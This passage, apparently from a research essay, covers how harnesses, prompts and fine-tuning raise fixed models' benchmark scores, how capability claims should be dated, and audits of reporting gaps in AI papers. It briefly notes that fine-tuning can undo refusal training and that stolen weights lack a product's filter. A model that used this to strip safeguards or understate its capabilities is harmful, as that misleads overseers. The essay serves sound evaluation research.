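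With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text format in which one wrong line number or missing line break can make the whole answer unusable. The benchmark could not apply 69% of these patches. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the software produced the patches, fewer than 1.5% of which failed to apply. Even with the minimal adapter, about 68 of the roughly 108 patches that applied (63%) fixed the bug, although these may have been the easier tasks. Most of the 52-point rise therefore came from recording work the model could already do. METR would call the original failures spurious, and a tester who read the first few logs would have found the problem on the day of release.

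### Larger differences

Most of the differences Liu and Han found were within 5 points, but other comparisons on a fixed model found gaps well above that. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between leading models. In one of their main examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in SEAL, a standard harness for comparing models, and 55.4% in Claude Code. This 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in SEAL.

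Both scores come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a vendor of coding tools, with no rerun reported for either. The comparison with 4.9 points also depends on which models are included, since the six best models on any leaderboard will have similar scores. On another benchmark that Liu and Han cite, *Agents' Last Exam*, scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed.

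Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested far more combinations in *Harness-Bench*. They built 274 general office and software tasks, such as cleaning sales data or updating a set of records, and ran ten models in seven harnesses. A program checked the finished files and gave partial credit. For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 25.9 in a harness named Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. The same model did worst in OpenCode when Liu and Han gave it bugs to fix.

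The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs different models in shared harnesses, shows gaps of a similar size. Zhang and colleagues quote its results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness built for software engineering, and 34% in the leaderboard's general harness. GPT-5, on its medium setting, scored 46% in SWE-Agent and 12% in the general harness, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored nearly 48 points lower in the general harness.

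### Why do the results differ so much?

The size of the gain depends heavily on how bad the weaker harness is. Liu and Han compared three mature products, all of which let a model read files, edit them and run tests without trouble. Most of the very large gaps involve a harness that lacks something the task needs or that the model cannot use properly, as with the minimal adapter and the first agent for InterCode-CTF. The low scores on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard came from a general harness, which did much worse at bug fixing than a harness built for that task. In *Harness-Bench*, five of the seven harnesses gave Qwen3.8-27B between 58 and 65 points, and the other two, Goose and Nanobot, gave it far fewer. Yao and colleagues looked at paired runs of this model and found that it chose unsuitable tools or recovered from a failed tool call but did not finish the work.

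Context management matters most when a task produces more text than the model can hold at once. mini-SWE-agent never shortens the conversation, and with Qwen3.8-27B it ran out of room on 11 of the 45 hard tasks. This had little effect on its score, because the other two harnesses solved only three of those 11. Bug fixes are short enough that a capable model usually finishes before running out of room. The effect can be large when the model has less room. Liu and Han mention an experiment by Lewis in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could see only 20,000 tokens.

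Harnesses also differ in how much they cost to run. Zheng and colleagues ran seven harnesses three times each on 350 tasks, so chance cannot explain the larger gaps between them. On the Qwen 3.6-flash model, the best harness beat the worst, GenericAgent, by 24.3 points. GenericAgent was designed to save tokens, and it was the cheapest harness with all three models tested. On Qwen 3.6-flash, the full set of tasks cost $39 with GenericAgent and $104 with the best harness. When GenericAgent and an automatically improved version of it are left out, the best and worst of the remaining five harnesses were 10.3 points apart on that model, and 4.4 and 5.6 points apart on the other two. At least some of the 24.3-point gap is therefore due to GenericAgent's smaller budget.

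A stronger model may also need less help. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less from one harness to another (a rank correlation of −0.76). But a strong model's score can still depend heavily on the harness. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 67 multilingual office tasks in four harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 92.3 out of 100 in Claude Code, but scored 69.8 in OpenAI's Codex. The weaker GLM-5.1 stayed within one point across all four. Each figure is the best of three runs, so the exact gaps are hard to interpret, but a gap of more than 22 points is unlikely to be chance. Opus 4.7 also had its lowest score in Codex, so a model's fit with a particular harness seems to matter as well as its strength.

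The gap between the highest and lowest score also depends on how many harnesses are tested. Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs on SWE-bench Verified vary with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. At that level, seven equally good harnesses run once each would show a gap of about 4 points on average. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness once, so their smallest gaps, at around 5 points, could be mostly chance. Their results still contain a real pattern, because Nanobot came last with six of the ten models, which would hardly ever happen if the ordering were random.

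Finally, a harness can make a model more consistent without raising its best performance. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 36 long research and engineering tasks, three times each. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code gave steadier results in harnesses made for them than in a shared one, but the best of their three attempts stayed about the same. This improvement would be valuable to a company that needs a correct answer every time, but of little use to someone who can try an attack repeatedly and needs it to work only once.

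### A common unit for different tests

Percentage points have another weakness: ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues proposed a unit that applies to both. They asked how much more computation a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement without the new method. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain, and calculate it in four steps:

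1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C and measure its performance without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute, C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute, C′, that a model without the enhancement would need to match the result of step 2.
4. Divide the second amount by the first: compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means the enhancement helped as much as training with five times the compute would have. The definition assumes that developers train every model efficiently, meaning that no other use of the same compute would have given a better result.

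Toolformer, for example, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters (weights), to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. Fine-tuning changed the weights, so the model was not strictly fixed. Training GPT-J had taken about 1.5 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps used to measure compute. The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of that.

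Toolformer outperformed GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 20.7 times Toolformer's 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. Since Toolformer did better than GPT-3, a model without tools should need at least as much compute as GPT-3 to match it, so Davidson and colleagues record the gain as more than 20. On another set of question-answering tests, Toolformer beat a model trained with about seven times its compute, which supports a gain of more than 7.

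The table gives some of their estimates. The one-time cost is the compute used for fine-tuning, as a share of the original training compute. The running cost is how many times more compute each answer takes.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT's browser | More than 13 on question answering | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
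| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one language test, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent harness | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Minerva's cleaned data | About 5 on science, more than 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |
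| InstructGPT, fine-tuned to follow instructions | More than 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Many of the gains in the full survey are above 20. Fine-tuning has a one-time cost and doesn't make each answer more expensive. Prompts and harnesses cost nothing to install but raise the cost of every answer. For someone who needs only a few answers, even a 200-fold increase in running cost is tiny compared with the cost of training a model. The estimates don't include the labour of developing a method.

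### What the unit leaves out

A compute-equivalent gain applies only to the test on which it was measured. More training compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything, whereas a calculator improves only its arithmetic. InstructGPT had a gain in the thousands on one kind of task and no gain on many others. Calling Toolformer "equal to a model with 20 times the compute" would be wrong outside the tests on which it beat GPT-3.

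Many of the figures are also lower bounds, because Davidson and colleagues had to use the models that other papers had compared. If the largest model in a paper used 20 times the compute and still lost to the enhanced one, the true gain could be 25 or 500. Even the lower bound can be wrong when the two models come from different families. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in 2022 that developers had been training large models such as GPT-3 on too little text for their size. An efficiently trained model would have reached GPT-3's level with less compute, so the figure of 20 for Toolformer may be too high. Davidson and colleagues say they lack confidence in the individual estimates and consider them informative only as a group.

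The gain can also change with the size of the model. Step-by-step reasoning typically helps larger models more, but the survey measures each enhancement only at the scale its inventors used. Its examples date from 2023 or earlier. To express a 2026 harness result in the same unit, a tester would need a series of current models that differ only in training compute, but the harness studies above compare models from different developers.

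Multiplying the gains from several methods does not show what they would achieve together. Toolformer's search engine and WebGPT's browser both supply facts that the model lacks, so multiplying their gains of 20 and 13 would count much of the same help twice. Other methods may reinforce each other. Minerva's cleaned data gave a gain of more than 67 on mathematics, and adding a majority vote raised this to more than 2,000. On two science tests, Davidson and colleagues could establish only that the same combination gave a gain of more than 6. They leave the total gain from combined enhancements as an open question that would need new experiments.

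## Must a capability claim carry a date and a method?

New software may leave a fixed model's score unchanged or raise it by most of the scale. If someone says "GPT-4o cannot do this", a reader therefore can't tell what help the speaker had in mind. Whether the claim needs a date and a method depends on what it describes: a test, a model, or a model with its tools. Some notation makes these easier to tell apart.

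### Best known performance and reach

Let S(m, e, b) be the score that model m gets on a set of tasks with elicitation method e and budget b. Scores vary between reruns, so S stands for the average over many runs. Let E(t) be the set of methods that people know at time t. The best known performance at that time is the highest score that any of these methods gives:

P(t) = the maximum of S(m, e, b) over all e in E(t)

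The best known performance, P(t), cannot fall as long as the weights, tasks and budget stay the same and nobody loses a method. P(t) is the maximum score across all known methods, and adding a method cannot lower that maximum. Suppose a model scores 45% with the best harness of 2025. If a new harness gives 38% in 2026, P(t) stays at 45%, but if another gives 60%, P(t) rises to 60%.

The maximum has to be found separately for each model, because the best method for one may work poorly for another. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) reports that a good prompt for GPT-4o is not necessarily good for GPT-5, and that detailed instructions can interfere with a stronger model's own way of reasoning.

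A model's reach is the upper limit of S over all methods that fit within the budget, including those that nobody has invented. In the example above, the model's reach is at least 60%, but it could be 61% or 95%. Nobody can measure reach directly, and testers rarely measure even P(t), because they try only a few of the methods known at the time. The elicitation gap therefore has two parts. More careful work at the time could have closed the distance from the tester's score to P(t), but closing the remaining distance to the model's reach would have required methods that nobody had invented yet.

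### Which claims can a later method overturn?

Suppose that a model passes a test if it solves at least 70% of the tasks. The table compares four claims about it.

| Claim | What has to be true | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| "It scored 31%" | This method and budget gave 31% | A marking error |
| "It can pass" | At least one method gives 70% or more | Evidence that the demonstration was luck or used leaked answers |
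| "It could not pass with the methods of date t" | P(t) is below 70% | A method that people knew at the time but the tester missed |
| "It cannot pass" | The model's reach is below 70% | Any method that gives 70% or more, whenever somebody invents it |

A newly invented method can refute only the last claim, and this could happen for as long as people keep looking. Later failures with other methods do not refute "It can pass". The claim about the methods of date t can still be wrong if the tester overlooked one already in use.

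This asymmetry holds only if the demonstration is sound. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) warns that a failure in one setting is not reliable evidence that a model lacks a skill, since rewording the request often fixes the failure, and that a single success is weak evidence of a general ability, especially if someone picked it for a demonstration. Harding and Sharadin give an extreme example in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* A program that outputs random words has a tiny chance of producing the right answer to any given question, but nobody would say that it can answer questions. A capability claim therefore needs reliable success over a range of tasks.

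Showing that a model can't do a task is hard even with a single method. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use a rule of thumb from statistics: if a model fails all of n attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 128 straight failures, that limit is 2.3%. A model with that success rate would solve the problem about 23 times in 1,000 attempts, on average. Other methods add to the uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that success depends on how a user puts the task to the system, and in practice on the user's skill, which makes it particularly hard to ensure that a capability is absent.

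### Was the earlier claim false?

GPT-4o went from solving 26 of the 85 tasks on InterCode-CTF, the high-school hacking test, to solving 79 with the same weights. A tester in August 2024 who ran only the benchmark's original agent and set the pass mark at 70% might have written "GPT-4o cannot pass this test". There are at least four views of what was wrong with that sentence.

According to Gringras and Salahshoor, a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation set-up describes only the set-up that was tested. On this view, a tester who saw GPT-4o fail with ten turns and a shortened history had no grounds for a claim about GPT-4o in general. They also describe how a reader moves from one weak result to "AI can't do X" when the tester used an older model, turned reasoning off, supplied no tools, and mentioned none of this in the abstract. Small handicaps can add up. If nine separate choices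 each preserve 95% of a model's performance, 63% remains, and if each preserves 90%, 39% remains. Gringras and Salahshoor call this a simplification, since the choices interact and one can make up for another.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses the same idea when it defines a capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. This is good advice about reporting, because a claim that names its set-up will rarely turn out false. But it leaves too much out as an account of what a capability is. If GPT-4o's capabilities under the original agent and under the later one are two separate facts, the first tester missed nothing, and it is hard to explain why anyone should try to elicit a model's capabilities well. A developer deciding on a release also needs to know what the model will do in set-ups that other people choose.

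**It was false from the start.** Harding and Sharadin treat a capability as a standing property of the model that elicitation reveals. They compare a model with Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and still has that ability in a dark room, though he makes mistakes there. They identify a model with its weights and architecture, and count prompts, sampling rules and most other software as background conditions, like the lighting. Roughly, a model can do something if it reliably succeeds when it "tries" under some set of background conditions. On this account, GPT-4o could pass the test all along, and the tester had good evidence for a false claim. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites this account in describing what capability evaluations measure.

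The definition covers all background conditions, but the evaluation procedure Harding and Sharadin derive from it tests only several sets of conditions. A tester can stop after finding one set that works, but finding none shows only that those sets failed, which is the asymmetry described above. Their account also needs a limit on resources such as time. The time Kevin has to look at each vase is one of their background conditions, and if it is unlimited, a claim that a model "can" do something may be true but of no practical interest.

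**The earlier claim was true of a different system.** Zhang and colleagues, who want harnesses disclosed whenever agents are compared, write the score as B(M, H) because it depends on both the model M and the harness H. People read such a score as a fact about the model, about progress on the benchmark, or about the agent they might deploy, and Zhang and colleagues consider only the last reading well defined. In a long task, the model sees only what the harness shows it and remembers between steps only what the harness feeds back, so recovering from errors depends largely on the harness. An automated process rewrote the harness around GPT-5.4, and the score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. The result was a better agent containing the same model. Likewise, GPT-4o with the original agent still fails InterCode-CTF today, and the system that passes is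 a new one.

The joint account suits a company choosing a product, which will run one particular combination. It is much less suited to a decision about releasing weights, because anyone who has the weights can build the other system. It also makes the boundary of a "system" hard to draw. It is unclear whether a ReAct loop, which is a few lines of software around an ordinary prompt, makes a new system, or whether a single sentence asking the model to plan first does. Harding and Sharadin have a similar difficulty in saying where a model ends. They accept that especially complex scaffolding can amount to a new model, and they regard the choice of boundary as largely a convention. Their account and the joint one can therefore give different answers about GPT-4o even when all the facts are agreed.

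**The tester's claim was incomplete, and adding a date would not have completed it.** S(m, e, b) does not depend on time, so the same weights with the same prompt and budget give the same average score in 2024 and 2026. The claim "GPT-4o does not pass with the original agent, ten turns and one attempt" would have been true then and would still be true now. A date only stands in for the methods and budget that people tend to use in a given year.

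The number of attempts matters as much as the method. Wang and colleagues define a problem as beyond a model if the success rate is below 2.3%, the limit from 128 failed attempts, and as within its capability if the rate is at least 12.5%, or one success in eight attempts. They use these thresholds to argue that reinforcement learning, which further trains a model by rewarding correct answers, creates capabilities that the model did not have. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem in 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of attempts. If training raises each step to 70%, the rate becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and the problem moves from beyond the model to within its capability. Other researchers cited by Wang and colleagues hold that this kind of training only brings out what the model could already do. Part of the dispute depends on the choice of 128 attempts.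 With 1,000 attempts, the model in this example would have about a 91% chance of solving the problem at least once without the extra training.

### Dating the evidence

Harding and Sharadin's view is the best fit for decisions about releasing a model, as long as the capability claim also names a budget and the kinds of method it covers. Anyone who obtains the weights gets everything the model can do, including capabilities nobody has found yet. The claim should also distinguish between two things a date might apply to.

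When a model's weights are fixed, the date in a claim about what it cannot do should apply to the evidence rather than to the model. Suppose a manufacturer sells a lock in 2024 and a burglar first learns to pick it in 2026. The weakness was there on the day of sale, and only people's knowledge of it changed. It is therefore false to say "In 2024 this lock was unpickable", but still true to say "By 2024 nobody had found a way to pick it". Similarly, "In August 2024, GPT-4o could not pass" attaches the date to the model, although the weights of that version have not changed since. A better claim is "As of August 2024, our tests with these methods had not found a way for GPT-4o to pass", which attaches the date to the search.

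Harding and Sharadin distinguish "Jian can hit a home run" from "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch", and define model capabilities as abilities of the first kind, which have no date. But the capability itself does need a date when the weights change, as they do when a vendor updates the model behind a product name.

If the evidence is dated, a reader can tell which methods were invented too late for the tester to use. The date also helps identify the version tested and any settings that nobody thought to list. But a date can't replace the list of methods. The phrase "with the methods of August 2024" suggests that the tester tried whatever was available that month. Our imaginary tester tried one weak agent when better methods were already known, so a date alone would have made the search look far more thorough than it was.

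The lock example also shows why two people can need different claims. A householder in 2024 was fairly safe as long as no burglar knew the trick, so they needed a claim about the best method known that year. The manufacturer cannot recall the locks, so it needs a claim that covers any method somebody might find during the locks' lifetime. A company that hosts a model is closer to the householder's position because it can withdraw the model, while one that publishes weights is in the manufacturer's position because it cannot.

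### Does the method supply the skill?

The most serious objection to reach is that it may be trivial, because any model "can" do anything with enough help. A prompt could contain the answer, or a harness could pass the task to a stronger model and copy its reply. In either case, success would reflect the skill of the person who built the method.

The objection also has a more exact, theoretical form. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a computer can, given the right program and unlimited memory and time. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) cites results showing that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, are Turing-complete when their resources are unbounded, although those of a fixed depth may not be. If this held for a real model, a long enough input could in principle make even a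 weak one run any program, so its reach would include every task that a computer can do.

A finite budget rules out this version, because reach covers only methods that fit within b, and most models can take in only a limited amount of text at once. But the budget doesn't prevent cheating, because the answer to a hard problem may be a single word, which fits into any budget.

Harding and Sharadin exclude such cases by requiring the model to be "trying" to do the task, and they suggest testing this through its behaviour. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model still outputs 57 if the user changes 23 to 24, so it wasn't adding. A model that is adding changes its answer when the numbers change and keeps it when the user only rewords the question. Harding and Sharadin concede that the test has limits. In translation,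 for instance, almost any change to the input is relevant, and a tester who cannot see the training data may find it hard to tell memory from skill. Requiring success on many tasks also helps, particularly if the tester fixes the method before drawing the tasks, because the prompt then cannot contain the answers.

These conditions still allow a method that teaches the model the skill being tested. A prompt might contain a complete procedure for solving a class of problems, and a model that follows it correctly on new problems meets every condition so far. It is hard to say whether such a model already had the skill or got it from the prompt. Several researchers have tried to measure how much information this kind of help contains.

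*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) measures how much prompting a model needs to show a behaviour. A soft prompt is a short series of artificial tokens, which are lists of numbers that take the place of words in the input. Training adjusts these numbers to make the model do the task as well as possible, without changing the model's weights. The "conditional distance" to a behaviour is the smallest number of artificial tokens the model needs to reach a chosen standard. A distance of one means that the model needed very little prompting, but if no number of tokens is enough, the model may not support the behaviour at all.

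Nordby tried this on small open models from the Pythia family. The task was to repeat a nine-token string indefinitely. In a model with 410 million weights, one artificial token cut the loss (a measure of prediction error) from 15.46 to 2.82, and 64 tokens cut it to 0.002. Even 64 tokens did not improve ordinary text prediction, which the model had already been trained on intensively. The method needs access to the model's internals, and its search can miss the best patterns. An artificial token can also carry much more task-specific information than a word, so the number of tokens does not show how long equivalent English instructions would be.

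A related measure applies to fine-tuning, where the weights do change. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many bits of useful information a model absorbs from its training examples. At each example, the method counts the bits needed to encode the correct answer given the model's prediction, and a better prediction means fewer bits. It adds up these counts and subtracts the number of bits the finished model would need for the same number of new examples. Suppose four examples take 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits during training, for a total of 7, and the finished model needs 1 bit for each new example. Four new examples would then take 4 bits, so the model has absorbed 3 bits.

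If a model shows a skill after training on very few bits of information, it probably had the skill already, because teaching a new one should take more. Before that training, the model can fail whether the skill is hidden or missing. The result depends on the training procedure as well as the model. A single well-chosen example can also reveal much of the underlying rule, so a low count may not mean the skill was already there.

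A method from Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) is a good test of these ideas because it uses help from another model. They gave a small set of questions without answers to Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with only its initial training, and to its finished version, which had been trained further. They recorded the difference in internal activity between the two, translated it into the internal format of the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, and added it while that model worked. The larger model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, with no change to its weights. Its finished version scored 67.8%.

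The added signal came from a model with training that the larger one lacked. But the signal was only one direction per layer, which leaves little room for mathematical knowledge, and the larger model already solved most of the problems without it. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the method helps more where the model's initial training had already developed the skill, and that it mainly makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. So most of the ability was probably the larger model's own. The researchers call a capability "latent" if steering or prompting can bring it out and "absent" if it requires training. By that definition, a tester can confirm that a capability is latent only after somebody has found a method that brings it out.

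Harnesses often help a model by checking its work. In the earlier five-step problem, the model gets each step right 30% of the time, so it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. If a harness can detect a correct step and allows four tries at each, the model gets through a step 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴) and through the whole problem about 25% of the time. The model still writes every step, but the harness identifies the correct ones. In some tasks, such as hacking, this checking takes almost no effort. In others it requires an expert, who then supplies a large part of the skill.

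*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, offers a way to separate these contributions. It measures the success rate on a step without help ("natural capability"), with the correct results of the earlier steps supplied ("intrinsic capability"), and with false results supplied ("resilience capability"). If a model fails without help but succeeds with the correct results, the earlier steps were the obstacle and the model can do the later step itself. If it scores lower with false results than without help, it is relying on the results it receives without checking them.

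Comparing several models in the same harness is an easier check. If a harness supplied the whole skill, the choice of model would hardly matter. In Google's Naptime harness, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did far worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro on the buffer overflow tests, so the harness clearly did not supply the whole skill. The one extra sentence that raised Flash's score cannot have taught it to exploit software either.

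Whether a skill comes from the weights or the harness matters less when the question is about harm. A criminal who downloads a harness and runs it with a released model can do the same damage either way. The risk depends on whether that person could have done it without the model and how easily they can get the method. Withholding the model achieves little if the method already contains everything needed. But if the method is a general-purpose loop that thousands of people use for ordinary programming, it is no reassurance that the model can't do the task by itself, because hardly anyone will use it that way.

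### Access can get worse

Best known performance can only rise, but accessible performance may fall. Accessible performance is the best score a given user can get at a given time with the methods, budget and access they have. When DeepSeek retired V4-Flash, users who depended on DeepSeek's service lost every method that worked only on that version. A vendor can also remove a setting or stop showing the probabilities behind the model's answers, which breaks any harness that relied on them.

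Content filters have a similar effect. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that blocks every output of some harmful kind. The product then lacks the ability to produce such outputs, but the model inside keeps it, just as a vase wrapped in thick padding is still breakable. Someone who stole the weights would have the model without the filter.

Training a model to refuse is harder to classify. Harding and Sharadin argue that it mostly changes how often the model tries and leaves its success rate when it tries unchanged. Further fine-tuning can easily undo it. But they accept that if refusal training worked so well that no prompt could make the model try, it would seem to have removed the ability, even though their definition might still attribute the ability to the model. Reach gives a clearer answer, because the model's reach through prompts alone would be zero, while its reach with fine-tuning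 could be as high as before. Which figure applies depends on whether the user can change the weights.

A statement about what the public can do with a hosted model needs a date even if no one invents a new elicitation method, because the vendor may loosen or tighten the terms of access without changing the model.

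## What should a dated claim state, and do published claims state it?

A dated claim should state the model version, the date of testing, the elicitation methods and the budget. Very few research papers give all of this. In an audit posted in May 2026 and revised that September, Gringras and Salahshoor counted how often papers omit these details and estimated how far the models in published tests lag behind the best ones available at the time.

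### How far behind are published tests?

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of research publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 on language models. Of 112,303 candidates, they kept 18,574 that test at least one named model on a practical task and report a numerical result. About a third are medical. The rest cover law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other fields.

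The papers use different tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor compared the models instead of their test scores. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number and puts GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they subtracted the index score of the strongest model tested from that of the strongest model publicly available on the test date. The median difference was 10.45 points, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the newer, larger Claude Opus 4.5.

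The lag grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. Authors moved to newer models, but not fast enough to keep up with the best available model, which gained about 12.5 points a year over the same period.

### How missing details affect the estimate

The size of the lag is much less certain than its existence, largely because many papers omit the details needed to calculate it. Only 877 of the 4,757 full texts that yielded usable data (18.4%) gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming no delay instead gives a median lag of 14.84 points, and assuming a delay of 365 days gives 3.83.

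Among the 746 papers that state their test date and use a model with an index score, the median lag was 3.52 points. This is close to the estimate for a one-year delay, so a 180-day delay may be too short. But authors who record their test dates may be more likely to choose recent models, and the two explanations can't be separated with the audit's data. The median stayed above zero for every delay tested.

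Missing version names cause a similar problem. In 1,897 papers, the strongest model was identified only as "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models. The audit treats this as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. The full text of 189 of these papers named the actual model, which was closer to the best available model than GPT-3.5 Turbo was in 119 papers and equally close in the other 70. If "ChatGPT" always meant the best model that any of its users could choose at the time, the overall median would fall to 2.21 points. That assumption is too generous. Of the 75 papers that ran tests after GPT-4o's release and named the OpenAI model behind "ChatGPT" in their full text, 46 used a model older than GPT-4o.

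A language model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, also did most of the reading. It extracted the data from titles and abstracts, and from full texts for the quarter or so of papers where it had a readable copy. To check the extraction, the two authors labelled a sample by hand. They agreed fairly well on whether a conclusion was about AI in general (a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed less on which model was the main one in a paper (0.68), which was below the minimum of 0.80 they had set in advance. Their plan required them to stop and revise the procedure at that point, but they carried on and later replaced the judgement with a fixed rule that picks the highest-scoring model listed.

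### What papers leave out

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models tested. V4-Flash flagged about 42%, but it missed roughly a quarter of the general conclusions in the hand-labelled sample, so they corrected the figure upwards. The corrected estimate is 50.2% using only one author's labels and 58.6% using only the other's.

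Even full papers often don't state how the model was set up. Many recent models let users switch extended reasoning on or off. Among papers that tested such a model, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated which setting was used. Most full texts (71.9%) described the prompting strategy, but of those on models capable of tool use, only 5.6% stated whether the model had any tools. Only 36 of 3,052 full texts (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their model. Among 2026 papers, the share was 3.0%.

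An earlier study of leading journals found fuller reporting but some of the same gaps. Ko and colleagues (2025) checked 159 medical papers published between November 2022 and June 2024. As Gringras and Salahshoor report, 96.9% gave the model version, but only 50.9% gave the date of the queries and 49.1% the exact prompt. 15.1% dealt adequately with random variation in the answers, and 6.3% reported whether the model had web access. A date takes no more room than a version number, so lack of space can't explain all of these gaps. Authors probably leave out the date because editors and reviewers don't ask for it. The habits of older fields may also contribute. According to *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a paper on radiology research, existing guidelines for medical AI don't fully allow for models that can answer the same question differently each time.

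### Does an outdated test give a wrong answer?

A paper can test an old model and still reach a conclusion that holds for new ones. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that how far a tested model lags behind the frontier does not measure how wrong the paper's conclusion is. They reran none of the tests, and nobody knows how many of the 18,574 conclusions would change with a current model and better elicitation.

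In a test planned in advance, Gringras and Salahshoor found no overall difference in lag between papers with negative conclusions and papers with positive ones. They estimated that negative papers lagged by 0.29 points less, with a 95% interval from 0.79 less to 0.20 more. If researchers often concluded that AI fails because they had tested a weak model, negative papers should lag further behind. So the audit gives no sign that outdated models account for the negative findings in particular.

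The same lag is still a bigger problem for negative findings than for positive ones, because a newer model can probably do whatever an older one did reliably, but may also succeed where the older one failed.

### What should authors disclose?

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Four items cover the exact model version, how researchers accessed it, when they tested it and why they chose that size of model. Others cover the reasoning setting and effort, tools, harness, prompting strategy, sampling settings and number of runs. The remaining items concern the comparison used, the kind of claim a paper makes, and whether its conclusion matches its evidence.

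The checklist's core is the exact version, the reasoning setting and the "capability frame", meaning whether the claim is about the best AI available, a product in use or one class of model. A journal could reject a paper without review for omitting any of these. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that stating all three takes about 500 characters, or two sentences. Their separate specification has a different core, the version and the test date, and they have not yet reconciled the two.

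The core of a claim should include the test date, because readers can't work it out from the capability frame. Even the auditors had to guess when most tests took place.

Zhang and colleagues ask for much more detail about the harness in their May 2026 call for disclosure. Their Harness Card has seven parts: where the code runs and under what limits, the tools, what the model sees and remembers, when the harness retries or stops, what it logs, how it checks the output, and what it has permission to do. The short version of their own card fits in a small table, while the full specification has 25 entries. A team that built its harness can write a card quickly, but a team using a commercial product may not know the answers. Vendors also compete on harness design and may not want to publish it. Disclosure is also risky for dangerous capabilities, because a complete description of a good hacking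 harness would help other people build one.

Zhang and colleagues also want authors to test at least two models in at least two harnesses, since a model's rank can depend on the harness. These tests take compute as well as time. Their experiment, with three models and three harnesses on 100 coding tasks, cost about $216, but one full run of Land's puzzle-solving system cost more than ten times as much.

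A checklist that authors fill in afterwards can't show the results they chose not to report. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators write down their goals, design and plan before they begin, register the plan, and explain any later departure from it. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason. The protocol requires the most planning time of the three proposals, but Carro and colleagues argue that it also saves effort by exposing problems before an expensive test starts.

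Registration works less well for elicitation than for drug trials, because testers often find the most useful improvements by reading failed attempts and so can't name them in advance. They can still state how many hours and how much money they will spend on improving the prompt and harness, and which tasks they will reserve for the final test. This would be especially useful for inability claims. A developer that hopes to find its model safe has an incentive to stop looking early, and neither VERSIO-AI nor the Harness Card has an entry for the methods a tester tried and abandoned.

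Developers' own reports have similar gaps. A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards. Carro and colleagues looked at then-recent cards from several of the largest developers. The cards all contained very little information about why the developer chose the reported benchmarks, whether it ran others it didn't report, and whether test questions overlapped with the training data. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the results are representative or the most flattering ones.

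### Official guidance

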